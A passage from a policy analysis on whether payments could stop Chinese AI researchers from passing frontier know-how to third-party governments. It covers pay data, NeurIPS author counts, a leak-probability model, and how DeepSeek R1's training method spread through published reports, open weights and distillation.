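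Later that month the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical, though the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen that month, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

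These measures do not offer researchers pay or a place in a joint project. Of these, the exchange of testing methods would be most like the nuclear program of the 1990s, which also dealt with a narrow safety problem under close official control.

China has its own plan for cooperation, which would spread AI more widely. In July Xi promised to work with countries in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). An American program to keep Chinese know-how from third parties would need China's consent, but China is offering to share AI with many of them.

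A merger with DeepSeek looks even less likely. The US government ordered its civilian agencies to remove the company's products from their systems shortly before an early November technology conference in China, according to People's Daily's *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026).

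## Could a payment compete with what AI researchers already earn?

A payer could also approach Chinese researchers one at a time, without merging any laboratories, but it would have to compete with very high salaries. In the 1990s, a grant of less than $5,000 a year could multiply a Russian physicist's income, whereas the best-paid AI researchers in China and the United States now earn more than that in a day.

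### What researchers earn

The firmest figures come from company accounts. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) reports that Anthropic, an American AI developer, spent an average of $106,920 per employee per month in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.28 million a year. The headcount, from *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (EconoTimes, 2026), covers the whole company, so the average for researchers alone is probably higher. About $1.1 billion of the quarter's $1.7 billion in employee spending was equity, according to *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026).

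OpenAI's British subsidiary paid its 110 staff an average of £2.3 million (about $3 million) in 2025, up from £1.1 million the year before. About two-thirds of that was equity, and researchers received the largest packages, according to IT之家's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian article on the subsidiary's accounts.

Employees usually receive equity over several years and lose any they haven't yet received if they leave, so it works as a retention bonus. It gives them less reason to stay once they can sell it. By June 2026, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion, according to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026).

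The most famous numbers are less certain. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered researchers signing bonuses of up to $100 million. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, both said publicly that Meta was making such offers, according to *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁明亮Seerning, 2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site. A Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined several kinds of pay.

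Meta also offered one researcher, Andrew Tulloch, a package that could have been worth $1.5 billion if he earned the top bonuses and the stock did very well. He turned it down, then joined a few months later on undisclosed terms, according to 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), which draws on The Wall Street Journal. Kabir writes that Meta recruited a researcher with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion. If the researcher is Tulloch, Kabir has confused the offer Tulloch refused with the one he accepted. The claim that Anthropic offered a new graduate $40 million in equity over four years is weaker still, because the source for it in 新智元's *Anthropic开出2.7亿天价疯抢CS本科生！OpenAI迎史上最惨一周* (2026) is an investor's remark on a podcast.

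Chinese companies publish less about pay, so the figures come mostly from recruiters and unnamed employees. The most detailed figures are in *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a 2026 report by 智能涌现. The dollar amounts below assume 6.7 yuan to the dollar.

| Group | Yearly package in yuan | In dollars | People at each large company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top leaders | Over 100 million | Over $15 million | A few |
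| Well-known senior researchers | Over 10 million | Over $1.5 million | 10 to 20 |
| Best new graduates | 5 million or more | $750,000 or more | Dozens |
| Ordinary researchers | 2 to 3 million | $300,000 to $450,000 | The largest group |

ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) puts the top packages much lower, at 20 million yuan, or about $3 million. The table's figures for new graduates are easier to corroborate. They fit those of 彭 (2026), in *一批北大和清华博士，从字节和腾讯拿到数百万年薪*, whose interviewees said that first-year packages of several million yuan were no longer rare for new AI doctorates from Peking University. (The English version, Yicai Global's *AI PhD Holders From China’s Top Universities Enjoy Pay Boom*, translates this as "millions of US dollars", which is almost seven times too much.)

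Most people with AI jobs in China earn far less than this. In a recruitment platform's survey, starting pay for top algorithm roles was 27,000 yuan a month, or about $48,000 a year (Du 2026, *AI talent demand surges as top algorithm roles earn 27,000 yuan*).

Damien Ma, director of the research center Carnegie China, called pay at companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI "pretty comparable" to Silicon Valley's, according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026). That may be true for top researchers, but an ordinary Chinese researcher seems to earn about a third of Anthropic's average cost per employee, although that average depends heavily on how investors value the company.

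### The choice to stay or leave

A simple inequality describes when an expert stays:

**current pay + payment + attachment to home ≥ outside offer − costs of leaving**

All the terms are in dollars a year. Attachment to home is the extra pay a person would need to feel as well off abroad as at home. The costs of leaving include moving, forfeited stock and any legal risk, spread over the years the person expects to be away.

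Nobody has measured attachment or the costs of leaving in either case, so the table shows how large the two together must be for the expert to stay.

| | Soviet weapons scientist | Chinese AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Current pay | $1,200 | $373,000 |
| Payment | $4,400 | $1,000,000 |
| Outside offer | $18,000 | $1,283,000 |
| Attachment and costs needed without the payment | $16,800 | $910,000 |
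| Attachment and costs needed with the payment | $12,400 | None |

The Soviet column assumes a regular salary of $100 a month, typical of the mid-1990s, a full 220 days of grant work at $20 a day, and the lowest salary that North Korea's recruiter offered the Makeyev engineers. These figures come from different years, and the column also assumes the scientist keeps the full regular salary. The AI column assumes an ordinary researcher earning 2.5 million yuan and a buyer who matches Anthropic's average cost per employee. The $1 million payment is a round number. None of these pay reports mentions an offer from a third-party government, so the outside offer is a guess at what a rich government might pay.

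The Russian grant was more than three times the scientist's salary, but it covered only about a quarter of the gap between that salary and the North Korean offer. It would have changed the decision only for someone whose attachment and costs were worth between $12,400 and $16,800 a year. The AI payment looks better in theory because it would keep even an ordinary researcher with no attachment to China. If attachment and costs were worth $500,000 a year, a payment of $410,000 would be enough.

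But the buyer can raise its offer, and it has to pay only the people it hires. Adding $1 million a year to its offers to ten researchers would cost it $10 million a year. The payer doesn't know which ten the buyer wants, so to keep up it would have to pay everyone in the program another $1 million a year. Payers in the 1990s had the same disadvantage, but North Korea's recruiter was offering at most $48,000 a year.

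Preventing moves within China would be harder still. A researcher who changes employers in Beijing can stay near family and in the same country, so attachment and moving costs give them almost no reason to stay put. An insider at one Chinese developer told 智能涌现 that the company was doubling the pay of people it hired from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. A foreign payer would have to match the whole raise, which would be $373,000 a year for the researcher in the table. If the payment worked, the researcher would stay at ByteDance, and the know-how would remain just as available to the Chinese state.

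### A billion dollars a year

Paying 1,000 researchers $1 million a year each would cost $1 billion a year. Congress gave the Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention $28 million for fiscal 2007, which would pay 28 researchers at that rate.

The number of people who matter may be smaller. A headhunter told 智能涌现 that only about 200 people in China could lead the large-scale training of a new model, and a ByteDance recruiter described a list of a few hundred. Paying 200 people $3 million each would cost $600 million.

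Neither sum is large by the industry's standards. 杨 reports that Anthropic spent $4.8 billion on its staff in the first nine months of 2026. According to 宁明亮Seerning, the four largest cloud computing companies planned to spend more than $700 billion on data centers and AI chips that year, so $1 billion is about half a day of that spending. A government that thought the program would work could afford it.

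Employers can afford to bid higher, though, and they benefit from the researcher's work. Yang Ling, an assistant professor at Peking University who once belonged to a ByteDance program for doctoral students, told 彭 that a single experiment can cost from several million to tens of millions of yuan. A researcher who prevents a few failed runs can therefore save an employer enough to cover a salary of 20 million yuan. A foreign government would not get those savings, and it would have to persuade taxpayers to supplement salaries already much higher than their own.

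### How employers and researchers might respond

Chinese employers respond quickly when they lose people. Nearly 70 key technical staff left ByteDance's model-building unit during 2025. Late that year, the company raised its spending on bonuses by 35 percent and its spending on raises by even more. It also gave its AI staff shares linked to its chatbot, Doubao, and offered opportunities to sell them back. 智能涌现 suggests the departures may have prompted these measures. An employer could instead cut its own pay and let the foreign payment make up the difference. If ByteDance did this, the United States would be covering part of its wage bill and freeing money for chips.

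High payments would also attract people who don't have the know-how. More than half of the recipients whose records American auditors checked in 2007 had claimed no weapons experience, even though those grants were tiny. Someone on 27,000 yuan a month could increase their income about twentyfold by qualifying for $1 million a year. Checking who has the know-how would be difficult, because job titles don't reliably show it. Yang says that some interns at ByteDance have important roles and may even work directly on training models. Headhunters search the author lists of papers and software projects, but a name on a list doesn't show what that person knows. Their employer would know, but it would have a strong incentive to nominate its whole staff.

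The payer could confirm that a recipient had stayed in the same job but would still know little about where their knowledge had spread. According to 智能涌现, in job interviews with competitors, some Chinese researchers reveal how their team works, and interviews have become the most common way for technical details to leak. A researcher could therefore take the payment and turn down a competitor's job, but still pass on a method during the interview.

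Over several years, payments might also draw more people into the field. Chinese robotics companies have offered outstanding graduates up to a million yuan a year, and Yicai Global's *Chinese Robotic Firms Entice Fresh Graduates With Annual Salary of Almost USD150,000* reports that higher wages are attracting more talent. Robotics firms want more recruits, but a retention program that attracted them would have more people to pay. The post-Soviet programs could limit this by asking for experience from before 1991. An AI program could also set a cutoff date, but methods change so fast that within a few years many of the people who mattered would have entered the field after the cutoff.

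The payments might also appeal most to the researchers most likely to sell their expertise. Anthropic has started asking job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero, according to Fortune (2026). The people running a retention program would have more reason to worry about motives, since a researcher who joined only for the money would presumably consider a higher offer.

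### Compute, research access and prestige

Even the companies that pay the most have trouble keeping people. Meta hired 778 research scientists in one year and lost 785, according to figures 宁明亮Seerning takes from a firm that tracks AI staff. The figures don't separate resignations from dismissals, but the AI researcher Andrew Tulloch left by choice after about a year. He stayed until the company had launched its new models and assistant, according to Albergotti (2026) in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*.

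Some researchers choose the work over the highest salary. One at ByteDance told 智能涌现 that he had turned down a competitor's offer because the job combined unrelated tasks and left no time to understand any of them. A doctoral student in Shanghai was about to join one start-up when another persuaded him with a university post. Many younger researchers want to help train a leading model because they expect that experience to be worth more later than cash is now. These are anecdotes, and researchers can more easily put the work first when every offer is generous. Still, the anecdotes suggest that a payer that could also offer something scarce might spend less than one that offered only money.

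Compute is one possible form of payment. ByteDance already provides some to university projects, so academics evidently want it. A place at a leading American laboratory might be worth even more to a young researcher. However, both would make recipients better at building AI, which could speed up Chinese research, and researchers who joined an American laboratory could also take know-how back to China.

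Prizes and professorships would reveal fewer secrets, but professors teach, and some of their students will join the companies whose know-how the payer wants to contain. Chinese employers can also offer status. Tencent has put researchers from Silicon Valley in charge of whole teams, and headhunters tell candidates they could be one of several hundred top researchers at OpenAI or run the AI business at a Chinese company.

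### Who might still need the money

A payment would be more likely to attract people whose careers had stalled. The most likely candidates are staff at laboratories that fail or lose their chips to sanctions, and researchers whose work AI has taken over.

There is some sign of the first group. A recruiter quoted by ChinaTechNews says that fewer Chinese companies still train their own general-purpose models from scratch, and that only about a dozen can sustain the cost. More than 100 senior engineers and executives left the big internet companies in the year to late 2026. But unlike the Kurchatov Institute's physicists, who had been idle, they went to start-ups, competitors and older industries that wanted to adopt AI. About 30 of those who left ByteDance's model-building unit joined Tencent.

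Automation may eventually produce more candidates. Yang told 彭 that OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, could already do work that might have gone to graduates of less prestigious universities, and that new PhDs were replacing the previous generation of engineers. He expects the shortage of AI talent to ease within five years. That is one person's forecast, and employers are still competing for graduates. In the survey Du describes, 56.8 percent of the companies recruiting AI graduates wanted more of them than the year before.

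If a large group of such people appeared, a modest grant could matter again. A grant of $50,000 a year would double the income of an engineer who had lost a frontier job and could find only ordinary work at 27,000 yuan a month. The engineer's knowledge might be out of date in Beijing but could still be valuable to a government that had never trained a large model. Nothing in the 2026 reports on pay suggests that many experienced frontier researchers are in this position yet.

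## How many AI researchers does China train, and where do they work?

The cost of a payment program depends on how many people it must cover. Nobody keeps a list of the Chinese researchers who could help build a frontier model, so analysts count researchers who publish at leading conferences. The longest-running count uses NeurIPS, an annual machine learning conference that accepts about a quarter of submitted papers.

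### Where conference authors work

MacroPolo, a research center that closed in 2025, counted the authors at the NeurIPS conferences in 2019 and 2022. In September 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published a third count, *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China. NeurIPS 2025 accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors. Using AI tools, Ma and Yang traced where more than 10,000 of these authors, about 40 percent, earned their first degrees and where they now worked. The count treats anyone with a first degree from a Chinese university as Chinese in origin, so it misses Chinese students who went abroad for their first degree.

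China employed 41 percent of the authors and the United States 34 percent. Three years earlier, the United States had employed 46 percent and China 27 percent. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang 2025) gives the figures for 2019.

| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
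| With a first degree from China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Share of those with a Chinese first degree who work in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |

The share of authors working in China grew because Chinese universities produced more of them and fewer of those universities' graduates worked abroad. The two changes contributed about equally after 2022. If the share of these graduates working in China had remained at 57 percent, the country would have employed only about a third of the authors in 2025. Ma and Yang think more graduates stay because China's AI industry has plenty of jobs and American visas have become harder to get.

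If the sample represents the whole conference, about 10,500 NeurIPS authors worked in China in 2025. The same calculation for 2019 gives roughly 600. Part of the increase is due to the growth of NeurIPS itself, which accepted four times as many papers in 2025.

A change of method could have produced some of the shift, since the earlier counts used much smaller random samples. MacroPolo traced 675 authors for 2019, few enough for chance alone to move a share by about four percentage points. With 10,000 authors the chance error is closer to one point, but a bigger sample does not correct errors that arise if the AI tools misread careers or find some authors more easily than others. The Economist's *China's lead in the battle for AI talent* (March 2026) provides a good check, because it applied MacroPolo's method to a random 600 papers from the same conference, with almost 4,000 authors. It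 found that 37 percent of them worked in Chinese organizations and 32 percent in American ones, and that 68 percent of those with Chinese first degrees had stayed in China. China's lead is slightly smaller on this count, but the trend is the same.

The size of the American decline is less certain. Sheehan and Zhuang put the US share for 2022 at 42 percent rather than 46, which would make the fall eight points instead of twelve.

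### What a conference paper shows about frontier skill

A NeurIPS paper shows that its authors can do good research, but many NeurIPS authors have never worked on a frontier model. The conference covers topics ranging from new capabilities to compressing models to run on cheaper hardware. An engineer who keeps a training run going across thousands of chips may publish nothing.

The measure probably overstates China's strength. Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, as The Economist notes, and Chinese companies that release their models openly may also be more willing to publish. Much of the best American talent works in laboratories that keep their methods secret. Students make up 47 percent of China's active AI researchers, against about 30 percent in the West, and many of them have not yet proved themselves in a company.

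Staff lists from the laboratories give a closer view of who works on frontier AI, though they cover few people. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025) reports that seven of the 11 researchers Meta named when it announced its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025 were born in China. The Economist found that 15 percent of the 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. That list included marketing and design staff, so the share among researchers may be higher. By comparison, about 35 percent of NeurIPS authors at American institutions had a first degree from China, the same share as had one from the United States.

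So the count of 10,500 authors in China is a poor estimate of how many people there could build a frontier model today, but a better one of how many could learn to if a company hired them. China also keeps training more. Nine of the ten universities where the most NeurIPS authors earned their first degrees are Chinese, and Tsinghua University alone accounts for 4 percent of all authors, compared with 1 percent for MIT. By contrast, the Soviet Union's successors had stopped expanding their weapons complex by the time the payments began in the 1990s, so the number of experts to pay was mostly shrinking.

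### Those who reached the United States mostly stayed

The 69 percent in the table covers only one year's authors, but a stay rate requires following the same people over time. MacroPolo's 2019 sample included 100 people with Chinese first degrees who were working or studying at American institutions, and Sheehan and Zhuang looked up where each one was in 2025.

Of the 100 researchers, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone to other countries. Among those who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral jobs. Because the sample is only 100 people, the stay rate for the group they represent could be from about 79 to 92 percent. Even the lower figure is high for a period that included a pandemic, visa delays and accusations of espionage.

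Nine out of ten Chinese nationals who completed American AI doctorates through 2018 stayed in the country for at least five years, according to *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Foreign students as a whole are more likely to leave. Figures from the AAU, an association of research universities, imply that 73 percent of those who earned American science and engineering doctorates on temporary visas between 2017 and 2019 were still in the country in 2023.

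A job at an American university or company is one form of inclusion payment, and these stay rates are much better evidence that it works than the post-Soviet grants provide. It costs the government little, because the employer pays for work it wants done. But the ten who left show how much expertise a few people can take with them. Two founded companies, including the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, two became leaders at large technology firms, and five became professors at leading Chinese universities.

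The stay rate doesn't count the people who never came, though, and fewer now seem to come. Carnegie Endowment reports a "net gain" of 2,145 researchers for the United States in 2025 and a net loss of 1,729 for China. The arithmetic suggests that these figures cover moves researchers made over their whole careers, not in a single year. In the sample, 34 percent worked in the United States and 13 percent had earned their first degrees there, a difference of almost exactly 2,145 people. The US gain could therefore stay large for years after new arrivals had stopped.

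The flow of AI talent to the United States looks weaker in recent years. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the net inflow of AI authors and inventors at 324.6 in 2022 and 26.0 in 2025, both as twelve-month rolling averages. Its data identify talent outside China, so they can't show how much of the drop involved Chinese researchers. In September 2026, Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) described Chinese academics in all fields leaving the United States by the thousands.

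More of those who train abroad are also going home. The Economist found that 28 percent of Chinese NeurIPS authors with foreign graduate degrees had returned to China by 2025, up from 12 percent in 2019. This is compatible with the 87 who stayed, because The Economist's figure includes recent graduates and people who studied in countries other than the United States, whereas Sheehan and Zhuang followed people already at American institutions in 2019.

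The Economist's percentages imply that about seven in ten Chinese researchers outside China work at American institutions. A payer worried about expertise spreading to third parties would have no reason to stop moves to America. But conference data would not show the moves it did worry about, since a researcher who joined a secret government program would probably stop publishing.

### The people who built DeepSeek's models

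Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart drew their sample from a company's papers rather than a conference's. Their *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, which the Hoover Institution published in June 2026, covers all 356 researchers credited on DeepSeek's seven main papers. For an earlier edition, which they describe in *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base*, they wrote software to reconstruct each author's affiliation history.

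Affiliations could be found for 271 of the seven papers' 356 authors. Of these, 145 people, or 53.5 percent, had worked or studied only in China. Depending on the other 85, the share among all 356 could be as low as 41 percent or as high as 65. Ten of the core group of 31 people who signed all seven papers had only Chinese affiliations. The Economist, however, reports that none of the core contributors to one model, DeepSeek's R1, held a foreign degree. Both accounts may be right, since a researcher can have a foreign affiliation through a job or a visit without taking a degree.

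Eighty of the authors had been affiliated with an American institution at some point, and most of them are now in China. Most of the 13 who had spent at least five years in the United States had returned, and a longer stay did not make people more likely to remain. Johnston and Zegart conclude that American institutions have trouble retaining researchers.

This is compatible with the 87 who stayed, because Johnston and Zegart selected people who had worked on DeepSeek papers, and nearly all such people would be in China. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 Chinese researchers train in the United States, and that 870 stay, 100 go back to China and 30 go elsewhere. If 20 of those who went back join DeepSeek, and two of those still in America contribute to one of its papers, a study of DeepSeek's authors will find that 20 out of 22, or 91 percent, returned, although only 10 percent of the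 1,000 did. A sample of DeepSeek authors therefore can't measure how well the United States retains people.

The DeepSeek study is more informative about how few people a leading laboratory needs. A core of 31 people and a few hundred colleagues produced models that surprised American developers. If the United States keeps nearly nine-tenths of the Chinese researchers it employs, the rest can still give a company of that size dozens of people who know American methods. Even if the United States kept all of them, DeepSeek would still have the 145 researchers who had never worked outside China. An American payer would have no former supervisor or colleague through whom to approach most of that group.

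### Few foreigners go to China

China has tried to recruit abroad, with small results so far. It introduced a visa for scientists and offered them lucrative research grants over the two years to October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times. In Carnegie China's sample, 41 percent of researchers work in China, and about 39 percent work there and also took their first degrees there. Only about two percent of the sample, then, work in China after taking their first degrees elsewhere, and some of them may be Chinese.

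For every 30 researchers of Chinese origin in the United States, there was one of American origin in China, compared with one for every 46 in 2022. Even if every Chinese researcher abroad lived in the United States, this would mean only about 60 Americans in China among more than 10,000 authors. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) wrongly describes the ratio as one researcher moving from the United States to China for every 30 Chinese researchers in America. The "one" leaves out Chinese researchers who went home, which is by far the more common move.

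China has a large AI industry, some of the world's best models and money to spend, yet it attracts few foreigners. This is mildly reassuring about third parties, because a government with less to offer would presumably struggle to attract Chinese researchers. In the inequality for staying or leaving, attachment to home and the burden of moving seem to be large for most people. The comparison isn't exact, because Americans who turn down China already have excellent jobs and few speak Chinese. A third party could also make do with a handful of recruits, whereas China wants enough to change its whole research system.

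### How the size of the group affects the risk

Suppose each of N experts has a 0.1 percent chance of passing important know-how to a third party in a given year, and that the experts act independently. The chance that one particular expert does not do so is 0.999. The chance that none of them does is 0.999 multiplied by itself N times, so the chance that at least one does is:

**1 − 0.999^N**

With 1,000 experts, the chance is 63 percent, and with 5,000 it is 99 percent. If payments halved each person's risk, the chances would fall to 39 and 92 percent. Halving is a generous assumption. It is roughly the effect of the post-Soviet grants if they caused the whole difference Ball and Gerber found in scientists' willingness to work in a rogue state.

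The right value of N depends on who has the know-how that matters.

| Group | N | Yearly chance of at least one leak | With individual risk halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's core authors | 31 | 3% | 2% |
| People in China able to lead a large training run, by one headhunter's estimate | 200 | 18% | 10% |
| All DeepSeek authors | 356 | 30% | 16% |
| Round number | 1,000 | 63% | 39% |
| Round number | 5,000 | 99% | 92% |
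| NeurIPS 2025 authors in China | 10,500 | Over 99.9% | 99% |

Payments greatly reduce the risk of a leak from a group of a few hundred people, but have almost no effect on the risk from many thousands. To lower the yearly chance of a leak to 10 percent, a program would have to cut each person's risk by about 90 percent in a group of 1,000 and 98 percent in a group of 5,000. Paying the 10,500 authors $1 million each would cost $10.5 billion a year and still leave a leak almost certain.

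Counting only whether a leak happens is a strict test, however. With 5,000 experts, halving the risk would reduce the average number of leaks from five a year to two and a half, and lengthen the average wait for the first from about ten weeks to about five months. That is a small gain if a buyer needs only one person with a recipe. But if it needs a team whose members know different parts of the work, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found with biological weapons, fewer recruits could set it back considerably. A delay of a few months may also help in a field where methods age quickly.

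The 0.1 percent is an assumption, and the results are very sensitive to it. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) used a closely related model to estimate how long large groups can keep a secret. From three exposed scandals, including the US National Security Agency's surveillance of internet users, he calculated that each person's yearly risk of exposing the secret was between 0.0004 and 0.0245 percent. At the highest rate, the chance of at least one leak in a year among 5,000 experts would be 71 percent. At the lowest, it would be 2 percent, and payments could do little to reduce it.

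Grimes meant these as low estimates, because he assumed that every employee who might have known the secret did know it. He also studied people who exposed wrongdoing to the public. Someone selling a skill to a foreign government has a different motive and stands to make money, so we can't use his figures to estimate the risk for AI researchers. We can't estimate it from the few known sales of Soviet expertise either, since many sales may have gone unnoticed.

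Experts often wouldn't leave independently, as this calculation assumes. Colleagues sometimes leave together, as the Makeyev missile engineers tried to do and as about 30 people did in moving from ByteDance to Tencent. If 1,000 experts belonged to 100 teams of ten that always moved as a group, and each team had a 0.1 percent chance per year of leaving for a third party, the yearly chance of a leak would be about 10 percent, compared with 63 percent if the experts left independently. But the buyer would then get ten people who already knew how to work together.

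Sanctions, a wave of layoffs or a political crackdown could also raise the risk for every expert at once. If nobody is tempted for nine years and each of 1,000 experts has a 1 percent chance of selling in the tenth, the average risk is still 0.1 percent a year, but about ten people sell in that last year. Halving the risk that year would still leave a 99 percent chance that at least one expert sold. A steady salary supplement would spend most of its money in the quiet years, so a payer would do better to hold a reserve for the bad year, if it could act in time. The ISTC opened too late to do so, more than two years after the Soviet Union collapsed.

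Some experts are also more likely than others to spread what they know. If nearly all of the risk came from 50 people with debts, grievances or foreign contacts, a payer that could identify them would need to reach only those 50. Lists of conference authors would not help to identify them. Their employers and the Chinese security services would know more, but a foreign payer would have to ask them for help.

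## How does AI know-how spread when nobody moves?

The leak calculation included only experts who choose to pass something on. But AI companies also publish papers, give away models and code, and sell access to their best systems. A researcher who never changes jobs can still spread a method worldwide if their employer publishes it.

### Rebuilding R1 from the published report

DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, is the best-documented case. Reasoning models work through a problem in many written steps before answering. OpenAI had announced the first one, o1, in 2024 without explaining how it worked.

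DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), described the main stages of the model's training. The company first trained the model on a few thousand worked examples. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and gets rewards for good answers. Next it had the model generate many answers, trained it on the best of them, and finished with more reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained a sister model, R1-Zero, without the worked examples. It let anyone download the models, but it withheld its training data and many of its settings, according to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to copy the work.

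The first copies appeared within days and were very small. *TinyZero* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a Berkeley team's project page dated January 24, describes using R1-Zero's method to teach a small model a number puzzle for under $30. The Independent overstated this result in its headline, *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game*, since a model that plays one game is no substitute for a chatbot. On January 25, a Hong Kong group (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) described similar training on 8,000 math problems. The group had run many of its experiments before R1 came out, so DeepSeek's report sped up work that others had already begun.

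ByteDance, Tsinghua University and their partners reported a harder test in *DAPO* (2025), published on March 17. DeepSeek had applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters. The resulting model scored 47 percent on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition math problems. The ByteDance team started from the same Alibaba model and followed DeepSeek's published method, but its model scored 30 percent.

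That method, GRPO, has the model answer each question many times, then pushes it toward the answers that did better than average:

**advantage of an answer = (its score − the group's average score) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's scores**

Suppose the model gives 16 answers to a question and four are right. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, so the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. Each right answer then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. But if all 16 are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This happened more often as the model improved. The team began replacing such questions with new ones, which raised the score from 42 to 50, the biggest gain from any single change.

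Another practical fix loosened the limit on how much one training update could raise a word's probability. Under the old limit, a 1 percent chance could rise to only 1.2 percent in one update, so the model rarely explored unusual lines of reasoning. A further fix stopped the training from penalizing sound answers just because they ran too long.

When a ByteDance team used DeepSeek's published method, its model got less than two-thirds of DeepSeek's score. The team suspected that DeepSeek's report had left out critical details, which a DeepSeek engineer could probably have explained in an afternoon. The two companies also used different training problems, which may explain part of the gap. ByteDance closed the gap in about two months, then released its code and 17,000 problems so the next group could start from a score of 50.

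Released code had already helped both the Berkeley and ByteDance teams, which built on verl, a free software framework for this kind of training. Code contains exact instructions that a paper can leave vague, but it doesn't come with the chips to run it or a reason for each choice.

### Getting the missing data from the model itself

DeepSeek had trained some smaller models on 800,000 examples that it never released. Outsiders made substitutes by putting questions to R1 and keeping the answers that passed a check. Zhang and colleagues list one project, Light-R1, that used about 79,000 examples. Its 32-billion-parameter model scored 73.0 on AIME, against 72.6 for DeepSeek's model of the same size, though Light-R1 started from a base model that had already been trained to follow instructions, which gave it an advantage. Another project scored 57.1 with only 817 carefully chosen examples.

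Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025) shows which parts were easy to copy. The company, which hosts open models, planned to rebuild the whole process in three steps. On May 26 it finished the first, training small models on R1's answers. Its seven-billion-parameter model scored 52.7 on AIME, compared with 51.3 for DeepSeek's, though it did worse on another math test. The project page doesn't mark as complete the other two steps, reinforcement learning and the full sequence of training. None of the projects in the survey's tables started from the large base model that DeepSeek used for R1, so they reproduced the method but not at full scale.

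No inclusion payment to DeepSeek's staff would have prevented any of this. ByteDance's work spread the method within China, the Berkeley and Hugging Face projects spread it abroad, and none of them required a DeepSeek employee to move.

### What a downloaded model carries

A government that downloads a model gets a finished product and needs only enough computing power to run it. It doesn't get the data, the failed experiments or the skill to build a better version. But it can adapt the model, and it can use the model's answers as training material, as the R1 projects did.

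The available models are good. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, and *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that one independent index ranked it third, behind two American models. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed ones in the first five months of 2026. It also finds that Chinese models as a whole have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Both averages are based on benchmark scores, which may overstate the abilities of models tuned for benchmarks.

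A third party that only wants a capable model therefore has little reason to recruit a Chinese researcher. A joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) calls open-weight release a deliberate Chinese strategy, backed by state money, to make other countries dependent. Such a strategy would fit Xi's July offer to share AI with other countries.

### What distillation carries

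Companies that keep their models' parameters secret still sell the models' answers, and other developers can use those answers to train a weaker model. This is called distillation. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used this method. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model and trained a model from Alibaba on the resulting 10,750 examples.

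A student model learns selected skills through distillation, but it usually learns less if it is much smaller than its teacher. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that R1 scored 79.8 on AIME, while the models DeepSeek distilled from it scored 72.6 with 32 billion parameters and 28.9 with 1.5 billion. Epoch AI guesses from patchy evidence that distillation can cut the compute a developer needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

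Distillation is also a poor substitute for reinforcement learning, in which a model has to learn from its own attempts rather than another model's answers. A developer can use a rival's answers to get started in a new subject, but must then build the practice problems and run the training itself.

### The accusation of September 2026

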